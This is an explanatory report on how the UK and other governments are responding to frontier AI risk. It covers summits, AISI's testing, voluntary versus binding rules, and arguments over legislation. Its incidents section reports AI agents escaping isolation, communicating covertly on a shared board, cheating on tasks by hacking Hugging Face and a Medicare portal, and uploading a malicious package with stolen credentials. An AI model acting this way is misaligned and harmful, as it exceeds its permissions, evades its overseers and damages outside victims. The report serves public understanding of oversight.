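# Government responses to advanced AI risk: the UK, the AI safety summits and the enforcement power of regulation

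## The risks governments are responding to and what makes a rule enforceable

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Chinese developers are some months behind. The models write text and software, and companies increasingly run them as agents. A person sets a goal, and the model works towards it in a long series of steps, such as searching the web, running code or opening files, without anyone approving each step.

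In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Governments have since held three more summits, set up institutes that test models and, in a few places, passed laws. Much of what they ask of developers is still voluntary. To compel developers to act, a government needs a rule it can enforce, and a rule can be unenforceable for several different reasons.

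### The risks governments name

Cyber attack is the risk with the most evidence behind it. A model that is good at finding flaws in software will find them for an attacker as readily as for a defender. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 government departments (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). But public bodies run a lot of old software and patch it slowly, which is why the Australian Government warned its agencies of a "vulnerability storm" in a *Policy Advisory* on frontier AI. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) warned that AI was shrinking the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation, according to Cyber Daily. After an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in late November,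 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that its speed and nature suggested AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

One fear is that a model could give an unskilled person help with biological weapons that until now took an expert. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that in July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent as having "high capability" in biology and chemistry, the first of its products to get that rating. OpenAI itself both assigned the rating and decided what should follow. The campaign group PauseAI referred the company to the Australian police under a statute on biological weapons, which was about the closest thing to a relevant law that the group could find.

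Loss of control means an AI system acting outside what its developers or operators intend, in ways they cannot reliably notice or stop. It ranges from an agent that breaks its instructions for a few days to a system that nobody can ever shut down. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who run the UK government body that tests frontier models (AISI), states that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). It also reports "significant limitations" in current safety methods (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

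When Burnham spoke to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, he emphasised AI that builds its successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Burnham called it a "dangerous tipping point" because people might no longer understand or direct the resulting systems. AISI's letter offered some evidence that the process has begun. According to Faisal, OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. But this figure measures usage, and a company could spend heavily on agents while people still chose every line of research.

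These last two risks can arise inside the developer months before there is a product, so a rule that starts to apply when a model goes on sale would come too late. This legal problem was hypothetical until 2026.

### The incidents of 2026

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It had cut many of the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they got around both barriers and left messages for each other in shared company software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. Their repairs unintentionally erased the message board, and within days agents in a new round of hacking tests had built another. Many of these agents had tasks that no model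 had ever solved, and their search for ways to cheat led them to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it disclosed their involvement the next day. It later called the incident a "warning shot".

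On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, put out a notice about these events for businesses and government. Neither the agency nor anyone else in the Australian government knew that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government system five weeks earlier.

That agent was researching medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one health body, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from emails tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public.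 Staff there found the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI had sent it. OpenAI had therefore known about the breach for at least 29 of the 83 days before it sent the email. A duty to report would have addressed only the delay after OpenAI found the breach, and finding it sooner would have required better monitoring.

The damage was small. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said the agent had accessed aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He also said the system had not been compromised in any way. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, which described a model that had made the server carry out its instructions, read parts of the server's settings and left a small test file there.

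Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reported incidents of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they entered the real systems of three organisations. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a fuller analysis it concluded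 that the models had reasoned with a bias towards believing that nothing was real, and had acted recklessly.

On 4 August, government testers at AISI reported that the same model, which they had deliberately given internet access for a test, had taken unauthorised actions online (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). By October there were also reports of agents attacking government bodies in the US and Canada (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

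These incidents did modest harm compared with the catastrophes in official declarations. They still matter to lawmakers because the OpenAI and Anthropic models were in training, testing or internal use, with no customer involved. They also matter because the victims were outsiders, in Australia's case on another continent, who depended heavily on the developers to learn what had happened. The House of Commons science committee questioned Narayan about the Hugging Face attack in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). California sued OpenAI over the attack, and the European Commission requested information from both companies. Australia set up a taskforce to find out whether the Medicare breach was illegal. When reporters asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he gave no direct answer, according to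 Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### From concern to enforcement

A government that fines a developer has usually gone through five stages: recognising a risk, obtaining voluntary commitments, passing a statute, giving an authority powers under it, and using those powers. Governments can skip a stage or stop at any of them, and most have stopped before the last.

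Australia had recognised the risks of AI but had not made new rules to address them. In its April 2026 response to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) said existing laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, alongside a new AI Safety Institute. After the Medicare breach two months later, ministers could not say whether those laws covered it. They have since announced a dedicated regulator and mandatory safety protections. The new laws are due to start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), so these measures are still only planned.

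The UK relies largely on voluntary commitments, which are public promises by a company or a state that no court or regulator can enforce as such. A binding rule is a legal duty, and breaching it has legal consequences. The difference matters when a company changes its mind. AISI's access to models before release depends on agreement, and the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The report was raised in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, and Burnham replied by discussing the risks and benefits of AI in general. No British law obliged Anthropic to hand the model over. In October the minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government had been working with the labs and the US government "to retain access", which suggests that the access could be withdrawn.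 The talks had some success, as AISI was by then testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Voluntary action has some value. OpenAI let outside investigators in, and Anthropic published its incidents without a court order. States also make voluntary promises to each other, but signing a treaty such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI is mostly a statement of intent until the state ratifies it. The UK signed that convention in September 2024, and Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that Lord Clement-Jones was still asking ministers nearly two years later when they would ratify it.

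The British government promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models but has not passed them into law. In a Lords debate in January 2026, a speaker complained that ministers "have stalled" and that the parliamentary session was nearly over with no sign of the policy (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker objected partly on commercial grounds, arguing that companies had to prepare for heavy-handed measures that might never arrive.

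A law may also give no one much power to enforce it. Japan's 2025 AI law calls for companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalty for those that refuse. An authority may also be slow to use its powers, or new to them. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Four months later, it had "only sent requests for information", according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

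### Six questions to put to any rule

Knowing which stage a government has reached does not settle whether its rule would change what a developer does. For that, six questions are more useful:

1. Is there a legal duty?
2. Does it reach this developer, including one based abroad, and does it apply before release?
3. Can an authority obtain the facts, whether or not the developer wants to share them?
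4. Does the authority have staff who can judge those facts?
5. Does the sanction outweigh what the developer gains by breaking the rule?
6. Has the authority used its power?

For medicines, the answer to all six questions is usually yes. A company needs permission from a regulator before it tests a new drug on people and a licence before it sells the drug, so its duties begin long before release. The rules also reach across borders, because a foreign firm that wants European customers has to accept European inspectors. In 2014, French inspectors visited a laboratory in Hyderabad, India, that ran studies for makers of generic drugs. They had the power to demand the records and the expertise to see that staff had been manipulating heart traces. The European Medicines Agency then recommended suspending around 700 medicines that relied on the laboratory's work. Suspension meant that the manufacturers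 lost the sales of those medicines.

A regulator with strong legal powers can still fail if it doesn't understand the technology it oversees. The US Federal Aviation Administration had ample legal power over Boeing, but it had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. After two crashes killed 346 people, investigators found that the agency's staff had not properly understood the flight-control software involved.

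Rules for frontier AI are harder to enforce than rules for medicines in nearly every respect. Burnham wants developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and he wants independent experts to be able to check their work. But the Prime Minister's Office wrote that he had "asked" the companies to be transparent and was "offering" them AISI's help, which suggests that they have no legal duty to comply. Making a duty cover the relevant systems is harder still. The agent in the Medicare portal belonged to an American company and was not a product on the Australian market, so a duty attached to sales in Australia would not have covered it. Even the EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers what happened in the summer.

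The 2026 incidents are most informative on the third question. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues, two of them from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, is the fullest outside account of the Hugging Face attack. They worked at OpenAI's offices by invitation for six days in total. OpenAI set the range of dates they could examine, could redact any non-public information, and limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. They said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted, and they praised OpenAI for sharing more data when asked. They also admitted worrying, while drafting, that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. An inspector with a statutory right of entry would have less reason to worry about that.

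According to The Decoder, METR has since said that such an investigator would need to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. All of that information is on the developer's computers, as is the evidence that there is anything to investigate. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site until Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. Sometimes the developer lacks the facts too, as Anthropic's missed fourth incident shows. A power to demand documents can therefore give an authority only what the developer's own monitoring has recorded.

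Somebody then has to read the documents. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, which is unusual for a government body. Australia wants its own AI Safety Institute to carry out independent assessments, but the head of the Australian Computer Society asked of the staff this would require, "Where are those people in the plan?"

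Whether a sanction deters a developer depends on its size, the chance that the breach is discovered, and what the developer stands to gain from being first with a better model. Sanctions need not be financial. According to Information Age, the review that the Australian government commissioned after the Medicare breach suggested criminal penalties for the most flagrant breaches, and a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

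An authority that has never used a power may be timid, or it may have had no reason to use it, because developers comply knowing the power exists. The only way to tell is to look for changes in what developers do. For powers as new as the EU's, there is little evidence either way.

### Timeline

- **November 2023:** 28 countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit.
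- **May 2024:** At the Seoul summit, 16 companies make voluntary safety commitments.
- **August 2024:** The EU's AI Act enters into force, with its duties to follow in stages.
- **February 2025:** The UK and the US decline to sign the declaration of the Paris summit. The UK renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the fourth summit, in New Delhi.
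- **19 June 2026:** An OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare portal. The Australian government learns of it in September.
- **21 July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked Hugging Face.
- **2 August 2026:** The European Commission gains powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.
- **30 November 2026:** Burnham calls for an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, to be negotiated during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027.
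- **4 December 2026:** Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

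## The case for testing models first and legislating later

Successive British governments, the Trump administration and much of the technology industry have held back from broad AI law. The strongest version of their case is that AI changes faster than a legislature can write statutes, and a government that legislates before it understands the models will probably write bad laws. Most harm happens where people use AI, such as hospitals and benefits offices, and those places already have regulators. A country that builds no frontier models depends on foreign companies, which can withhold their products, and if it makes strict rules alone, the work will go elsewhere. On this view, governments should therefore test models first, and legislate later and narrowly, if at all.

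Someone can accept some of these premises and reject others, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

### Technology changes faster than statutes

Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, told Parliament in February 2026 that the pace of change was the biggest challenge his organisation faced (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026)). The Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, illustrates the problem. Parliament passed it in 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT came out, but it covers only search engines, pornography sites and services where users see each other's posts, so a chatbot that fits none of these categories falls outside it.

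But ministers did not have to replace the Act. Narayan, the AI minister, told the same committee three weeks later that they had asked Parliament for a power to bring such chatbots within it (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026)). Data protection law has kept up with new technology even better, because it sets out principles and doesn't mention particular technologies. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces it, said that those principles had stood the test of time, but admitted that some are awkward to apply. People have a right to have their data deleted, for instance, but it cannot be deleted from a trained model.

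So the speed of change is a good argument against a statute full of technical detail, but a weaker one against a statute that sets broad duties and lets a minister or regulator fill in the rest. But that flexibility gives ministers wide powers with little scrutiny. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, makes this complaint about a clause the government added to its cyber security bill in October. Smith accepts that the risks are real and that government has a role in reducing them, but objects that Parliament would have about one day to examine very broad powers of inspection.

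Rapid change in technology can make a statute out of date, but it also makes waiting to legislate more harmful. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), pointed out that live facial recognition was first used in 2016 and that the government was only now looking into regulating it. The technology had been in use for ten years without a statute written for it.

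### Governments should understand models before they regulate them

A week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Narayan expanded on this argument to the committee, saying the government would first build its own expertise, mainly in AISI, and then act quickly where things went wrong. Narayan thought that "static forms of regulation" might suit AI badly, and that AI was much more like the internet than a medicine. The government would therefore assess models before release and, in most areas, enforce the law afterwards.

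The events of 2026 give this argument some support. In February Narayan, just back from the New Delhi summit, welcomed governments talking less about "super long-term risk" and more about harms that people already experienced, such as violence against women and girls. Within five months OpenAI's agents had broken into Medicare's portal and Hugging Face. A broad AI law based on the minister's priorities that winter might well not have covered agents that misbehave inside a developer. But government testing did not uncover either break-in.

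A government that plans to learn before it legislates also needs a way to decide when it knows enough. In 2023 the House of Commons science committee asked for a gap analysis, a survey of the AI harms that existing law fails to cover. Chi Onwurah, a member of Parliament who sits on the committee's successor, asked Narayan whether the government had completed one. Narayan said he had not seen "a single look" at the gaps across AI, but that departments reviewed their own areas. He gave the gap for chatbots as an example. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had done the same. Without such a survey, it is hard to know what finding would persuade ministers to legislate.

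Another weakness of the plan is that testing requires access to the models. According to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), the Trump administration had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers not to share new models with AISI before release, and reversed that decision by October. In February Narayan had told the committee that AISI's access was unparalleled and that he had seen no reason to change its institutional design. A British legal duty to give AISI access would not have prevented the American request, and it might have left the companies with two governments to satisfy, but it would at least have given them a reason to refuse.

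### Existing regulators can deal with most harm

Breeze said that this premise depends on what AI most resembles. If AI is like electricity, governments can leave it to the regulators of the industries that use it, but if it is more like pharmaceuticals, it needs something more specific. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, preferred the second comparison and said that no developed country would consider doing without a medicines regulator.

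The UK has at least 13 regulators whose remits touch AI, but none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The headline fits the EHRC better than the other two regulators that gave evidence. Stephenson said the EHRC's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal functions. She said this amounted to a 35% real-terms cut over ten years, during which the commission had taken on new work such as gender pay gap reporting. Ofcom, by contrast, has about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, and Breeze said it had the resources to keep up. Malcolm said the ICO could always use more resources, but was about to get new powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses.

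More money would not give any of the three bodies the power to refuse approval to a new AI product. Chakrabarti asked Narayan which British regulators could block a system before it was deployed, and the main example Narayan could think of was the law on automated decisions. He said most other regimes assess compliance after release.

That is adequate for many harms. Stephenson described how the tax authority, HMRC, used AI to look for parents who had left the country but still claimed child benefit. In 63% of cases, the parents had not left permanently. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home by land from the Republic, so the data didn't show their return. Such a mistake is serious for a family, but officials can find and correct it, and they know which department made it.

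The 2026 incidents were different because they began inside the developers rather than in any regulator's sector. Ofcom's powers over AI begin when somebody deploys it. The ICO's powers also cover training, but only where personal data is involved. On this evidence, none of the three regulators is responsible for checking what a model does inside the company building it.

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights published its conclusions in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It called the existing law "patchy and confused" and said that developers were far too free to pass liability on to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses are often smaller and less able to prevent harm. The committee wanted an AI bill and a new regulator. Existing regulators had been less keen on a new regulator and preferred a body to co-ordinate them. The government's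 reply was due on 14 November and had not appeared by 1 December, when campaigners wrote to Burnham to complain (Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026)).

### A country that depends on foreign models can lose them

Smith argues that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and so depends on American and Chinese models. This is slightly too strong, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and many of the people who build the Gemini models work there, but it is American-owned. Dependence matters most for security, because a country is at a disadvantage if its defenders get the best models later than attackers do. In October, someone using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites.

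The best evidence on whether regulation causes such delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Its researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared whether and when each model became available in the US, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

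Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the US. That comes to 68 cases, apparently counting a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of them primarily to regulation. Nine seemed to have a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

The figures vary a lot by company. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and about 15% in the UK, more than any of the others. The models that arrived late were rarely the best available. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although European programmers could build on the model as soon as American ones could.

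Data protection law was the main cause of the delays, especially where companies had trained models on personal data, and it affected images, audio and video more than text. The UK and the EU have similar data protection laws, so the gap between 7% and 11% probably comes from how regulators applied them. GovAI attributes the gap to European authorities enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to say what it required of language models. If that is right, regulators can reduce delays considerably by making clear early on what the law requires, without any change to the statutes.

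The study can't show what a law on AI safety would do. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data ends. The study also relies on public sources to attribute delays, and a company that holds a product back may prefer to blame a regulator. The percentages don't measure what anybody lost by waiting, or whether users got better privacy in return.

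Smith argues against new powers over AI developers, citing the 7% as evidence that "regulatory friction" is delaying British access. But that figure includes delays with other causes, and most of the friction came from a privacy law that Britain already has. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, drew a more modest lesson, that policymakers should treat delays as "a factor" when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

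Late releases are also becoming less common. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached the EU or the UK late. Companies did restrict some models to selected organisations, mostly because of the risk of misuse. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to take Claude Mythos and its public version, Fable 5, offline worldwide, three days after Fable 5's release (CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026)). No European or British rule was involved. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is. Britain's dependence is therefore real, but declining to regulate protects it from only one of the ways it could lose access.

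### Rules made in one country move activity to another

The Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy (CITP) calls digital services "footloose". A few companies supply them worldwide, mostly from the US and China, and can often avoid a national rule or make it ineffective.

How easily a developer can avoid a national rule by moving work abroad depends on what the rule covers. If Britain required safety tests for any model on sale to British customers, the requirement would apply equally to laboratories in London and San Francisco, so moving would achieve nothing. The developer could escape only by withdrawing the model from Britain, which is the access problem again. If Britain instead regulated how companies train and test models on British soil, a developer could train its model elsewhere and still sell it in Britain. The premise that developers can move is therefore strongest against national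 rules on training and testing, the kind that would have addressed most of the 2026 incidents. GovAI's study is little help here, since it recorded where companies released their models and not where they built them.

Burnham's government has decided to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). That order is reasonable if an agreement is likely within a few years. If it isn't, and other governments reason the same way, each will delay its own law while it waits for the others.

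### What a trade deal with the US could rule out

Acting alone could also harm Britain's trade. In September 2025 Donald Trump and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum covering nuclear energy, quantum technology and AI. American companies promised £31 billion of investment alongside it. One of the deal's aims is "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", and lawyers at Pinsent Masons said that it could shape how British regulation develops (Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*).

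The memorandum made the deal conditional on "substantive progress" in wider trade talks, according to ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*, and those talks had stalled by December 2025. American negotiators disliked British food standards, the Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. Talks on the deal resumed in early 2026 but remained stuck on the tax and online safety, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. Trump has threatened 100% tariffs over digital taxes, which his administration said was "not a bluff" (Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). In August Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the tax. Days before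 he took office, British diplomats had been reassuring Trump officials that he would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

A finished deal could restrict AI rules most directly through a non-discrimination clause. The US has signed recent agreements with smaller trading partners, including Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia, that bar measures that "discriminate against U.S. digital services" (CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine*). A law on frontier AI could apply to any company that trains a large enough model, and most of the companies it covered would still be American. The US could then call the law discriminatory, as it has called the Digital Services Tax since 2020, even though that tax applies to any firm with more than £500 million in global revenue and £25 million from British users.

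Clauses that protect source code could interfere with inspection because they generally stop a government from requiring a foreign company to disclose its code, with exceptions for some regulatory purposes. An Oxford policy brief, *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024), found both the rule and the exceptions unclear. The rule might also cover training data or the interfaces through which an auditor would query a model. The exceptions may not suit audits before release, which would involve private organisations as well as regulators. The Trade Justice Movement, a British campaign coalition, argues that these clauses make it significantly harder to require safety testing or independent audits (AFTINET's *New analysis shows the UK-US Digital Trade Agreement puts Big Tech regulation*).

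Industry would also like to limit penalties. Project DISCO, a technology trade association's policy blog, proposes that regulators base fines on a company's domestic turnover rather than its global turnover. For an American developer with a small share of its sales in Britain, the maximum fine would then be a small fraction of what it could otherwise be.

Britain has not agreed to any of this text, but a minister who hopes to avoid tariffs has a reason to hold back an AI bill whether or not any clause forbids it. In the US, Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused AI companies of using trade agreements to obtain limits on oversight that Congress has declined to give them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Warren accuses AI firms of using trade deals to escape oversight*).

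### Who would legislate eventually

People who make this case disagree about what should happen after the testing. British ministers have mostly presented the delay in legislating as temporary. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the UK's approach as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than the US's. The October amendment to the cyber security bill fits that description.

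The Trump administration objects to regulation more generally. It has opposed attempts by US states to regulate frontier AI, out of concern that regulation would hold back development (CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*). In October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents, which Reuters took as a sign that the president's resistance to binding safety rules was shifting. But in November Trump told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

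In 2023 OpenAI publicly called for governments to license the most powerful models, according to CSIS. By contrast, the trade association behind Project DISCO now wants a "do-no-harm" approach, under which governments would weigh the possible harm to innovation before proposing any digital rule. Governments could still legislate, but the burden of proof would fall on those who wanted legislation.

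These positions differ in what evidence would change them. If ministers hold back because they do not understand the models, then AISI's results and the incidents of 2026 should make them readier to legislate. But if they fear losing access or provoking tariffs, those dangers would remain however much AISI learned, so they would never reach a point where they had enough evidence to legislate.

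## The case for binding rules now

Campaigners for binding rules start from something ministers already accept. In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the House of Lords that AI brings novel risks. She said that one of AISI's priorities was to track abilities that could help AI evade human control, according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the official record of the debate. She would not say whether a law would follow. The argument that one should has four steps:

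1. Governments accept that advanced AI could do severe harm.
2. Developers are racing each other, and one that spends longer on safety may fall behind, so competition pushes all of them to cut safety work.
3. A developer that has promised to test its models, or to show them to AISI, can change its mind when keeping the promise becomes expensive.
4. The public is therefore protected only if these duties are law and somebody can enforce them.

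Few opponents deny the first step of the argument. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative peer, denied the second in a Lords debate in June, according to Hansard (2026). Anthropic had let AISI evaluate its Claude Mythos model, and Young took this as evidence that AI companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Anthropic had held Mythos back from the public because of what it could do, but Watson thought a greedier company might have released it. Both argued from one company's handling of one model, which is weak evidence of how the industry would behave under pressure.

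The third step is hard to dispute, since any voluntary promise can be withdrawn. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists what voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee: access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Governments can change their minds too. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, pointed out in the June debate that a future government could repurpose AISI or close it overnight.

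Most opponents reject the fourth step. When the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked in May whether voluntary commitments were enough, Narayan replied that rules already apply to AI where people use it (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026). In June Lord Harper, a Conservative, pressed Lloyd on why the government had dropped its earlier plan to legislate. She said that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand their own sectors. But the earlier plan was for frontier developers, which no sector's regulator supervises.

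Lord Markham, another Conservative, rejected the fourth step for a different reason. He called AI a "winner-takes-all world" and argued that unless every country and terrorist group follows the same rules, a country that restricts itself will end up at the mercy of others. Young added that red tape favours big companies, which can afford compliance departments. That worry is reasonable for a law covering all AI, but weaker for one covering only frontier developers, which are already big companies.

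### A broad law and a new regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the broadest law. After ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, it found in its September report that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release and that AISI has no statutory power (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

The committee's AI bill would bind everyone in the supply chain, from the developer of a model to the business that uses it. Each would have to carry out due diligence by looking for and preventing unacceptable risks to human rights. This duty would depend on the company's role and be heavier for graver risks. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. A single independent regulator would write codes of practice and punish breaches, and could take systems off the market, according to Rijo (2026),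 in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

The committee recommends banning some AI altogether. Its examples include subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions. Rijo also quotes a passage that would prohibit developing "very powerful AI systems" that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to escape human control. The passage gives artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) and superintelligence as examples. This is one of the few recommendations that would clearly apply inside a developer's laboratory. It is also one of the vaguest, because it could ban all AGI or only AGI shown to be dangerous. The committee would leave the exact list of banned AI to a public consultation.

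The government responded to the committee on 20 November. The campaigners' letter of complaint is dated 17 November, but Open Rights Group published it only in December. The committee's main demand will have to wait because Burnham wants an international agreement first.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has been asking for a general AI law for longer. His AI Regulation Bill, first introduced in 2023, would create an AI authority to co-ordinate the existing regulators. In the June debate he said the law should set out principles such as transparency and accountability, and that businesses should appoint "AI responsible officers". He also wanted labelling, to help writers and artists whose work developers use without consent. He named no penalties in that speech. An AI responsible officer might catch a biased recruitment tool, but would probably do less about agents that a developer's own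 security team had failed to notice. Holmes also asked Lloyd what happens in a domain that has no competent regulator, a question that fits the 2026 incidents well.

Harper would support a short bill that told existing regulators to apply a set of principles, but not the creation of one regulator for all AI. Baroness Harding, also a Conservative, wanted a commission first, like the Warnock committee that studied human embryology in the 1980s. So even peers who want legislation disagree about whether Parliament should pass it now.

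The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report, published on 18 November, matches the events of the summer more closely than any other proposal. It identifies ten gaps in British law. Several concern developers directly, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, controls on models in training and internal use, protection for whistleblowers, and any power to halt deployment. The committee also suggests a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Health and safety law already works this way. An employer must work out which precautions are reasonable, and can't excuse an accident by saying that no rule mentioned the machine. But such a duty may be hard to enforce on AI developers, because most of the leading ones are based in the US and China, which the committee describes as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach.

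### A ban on superintelligence

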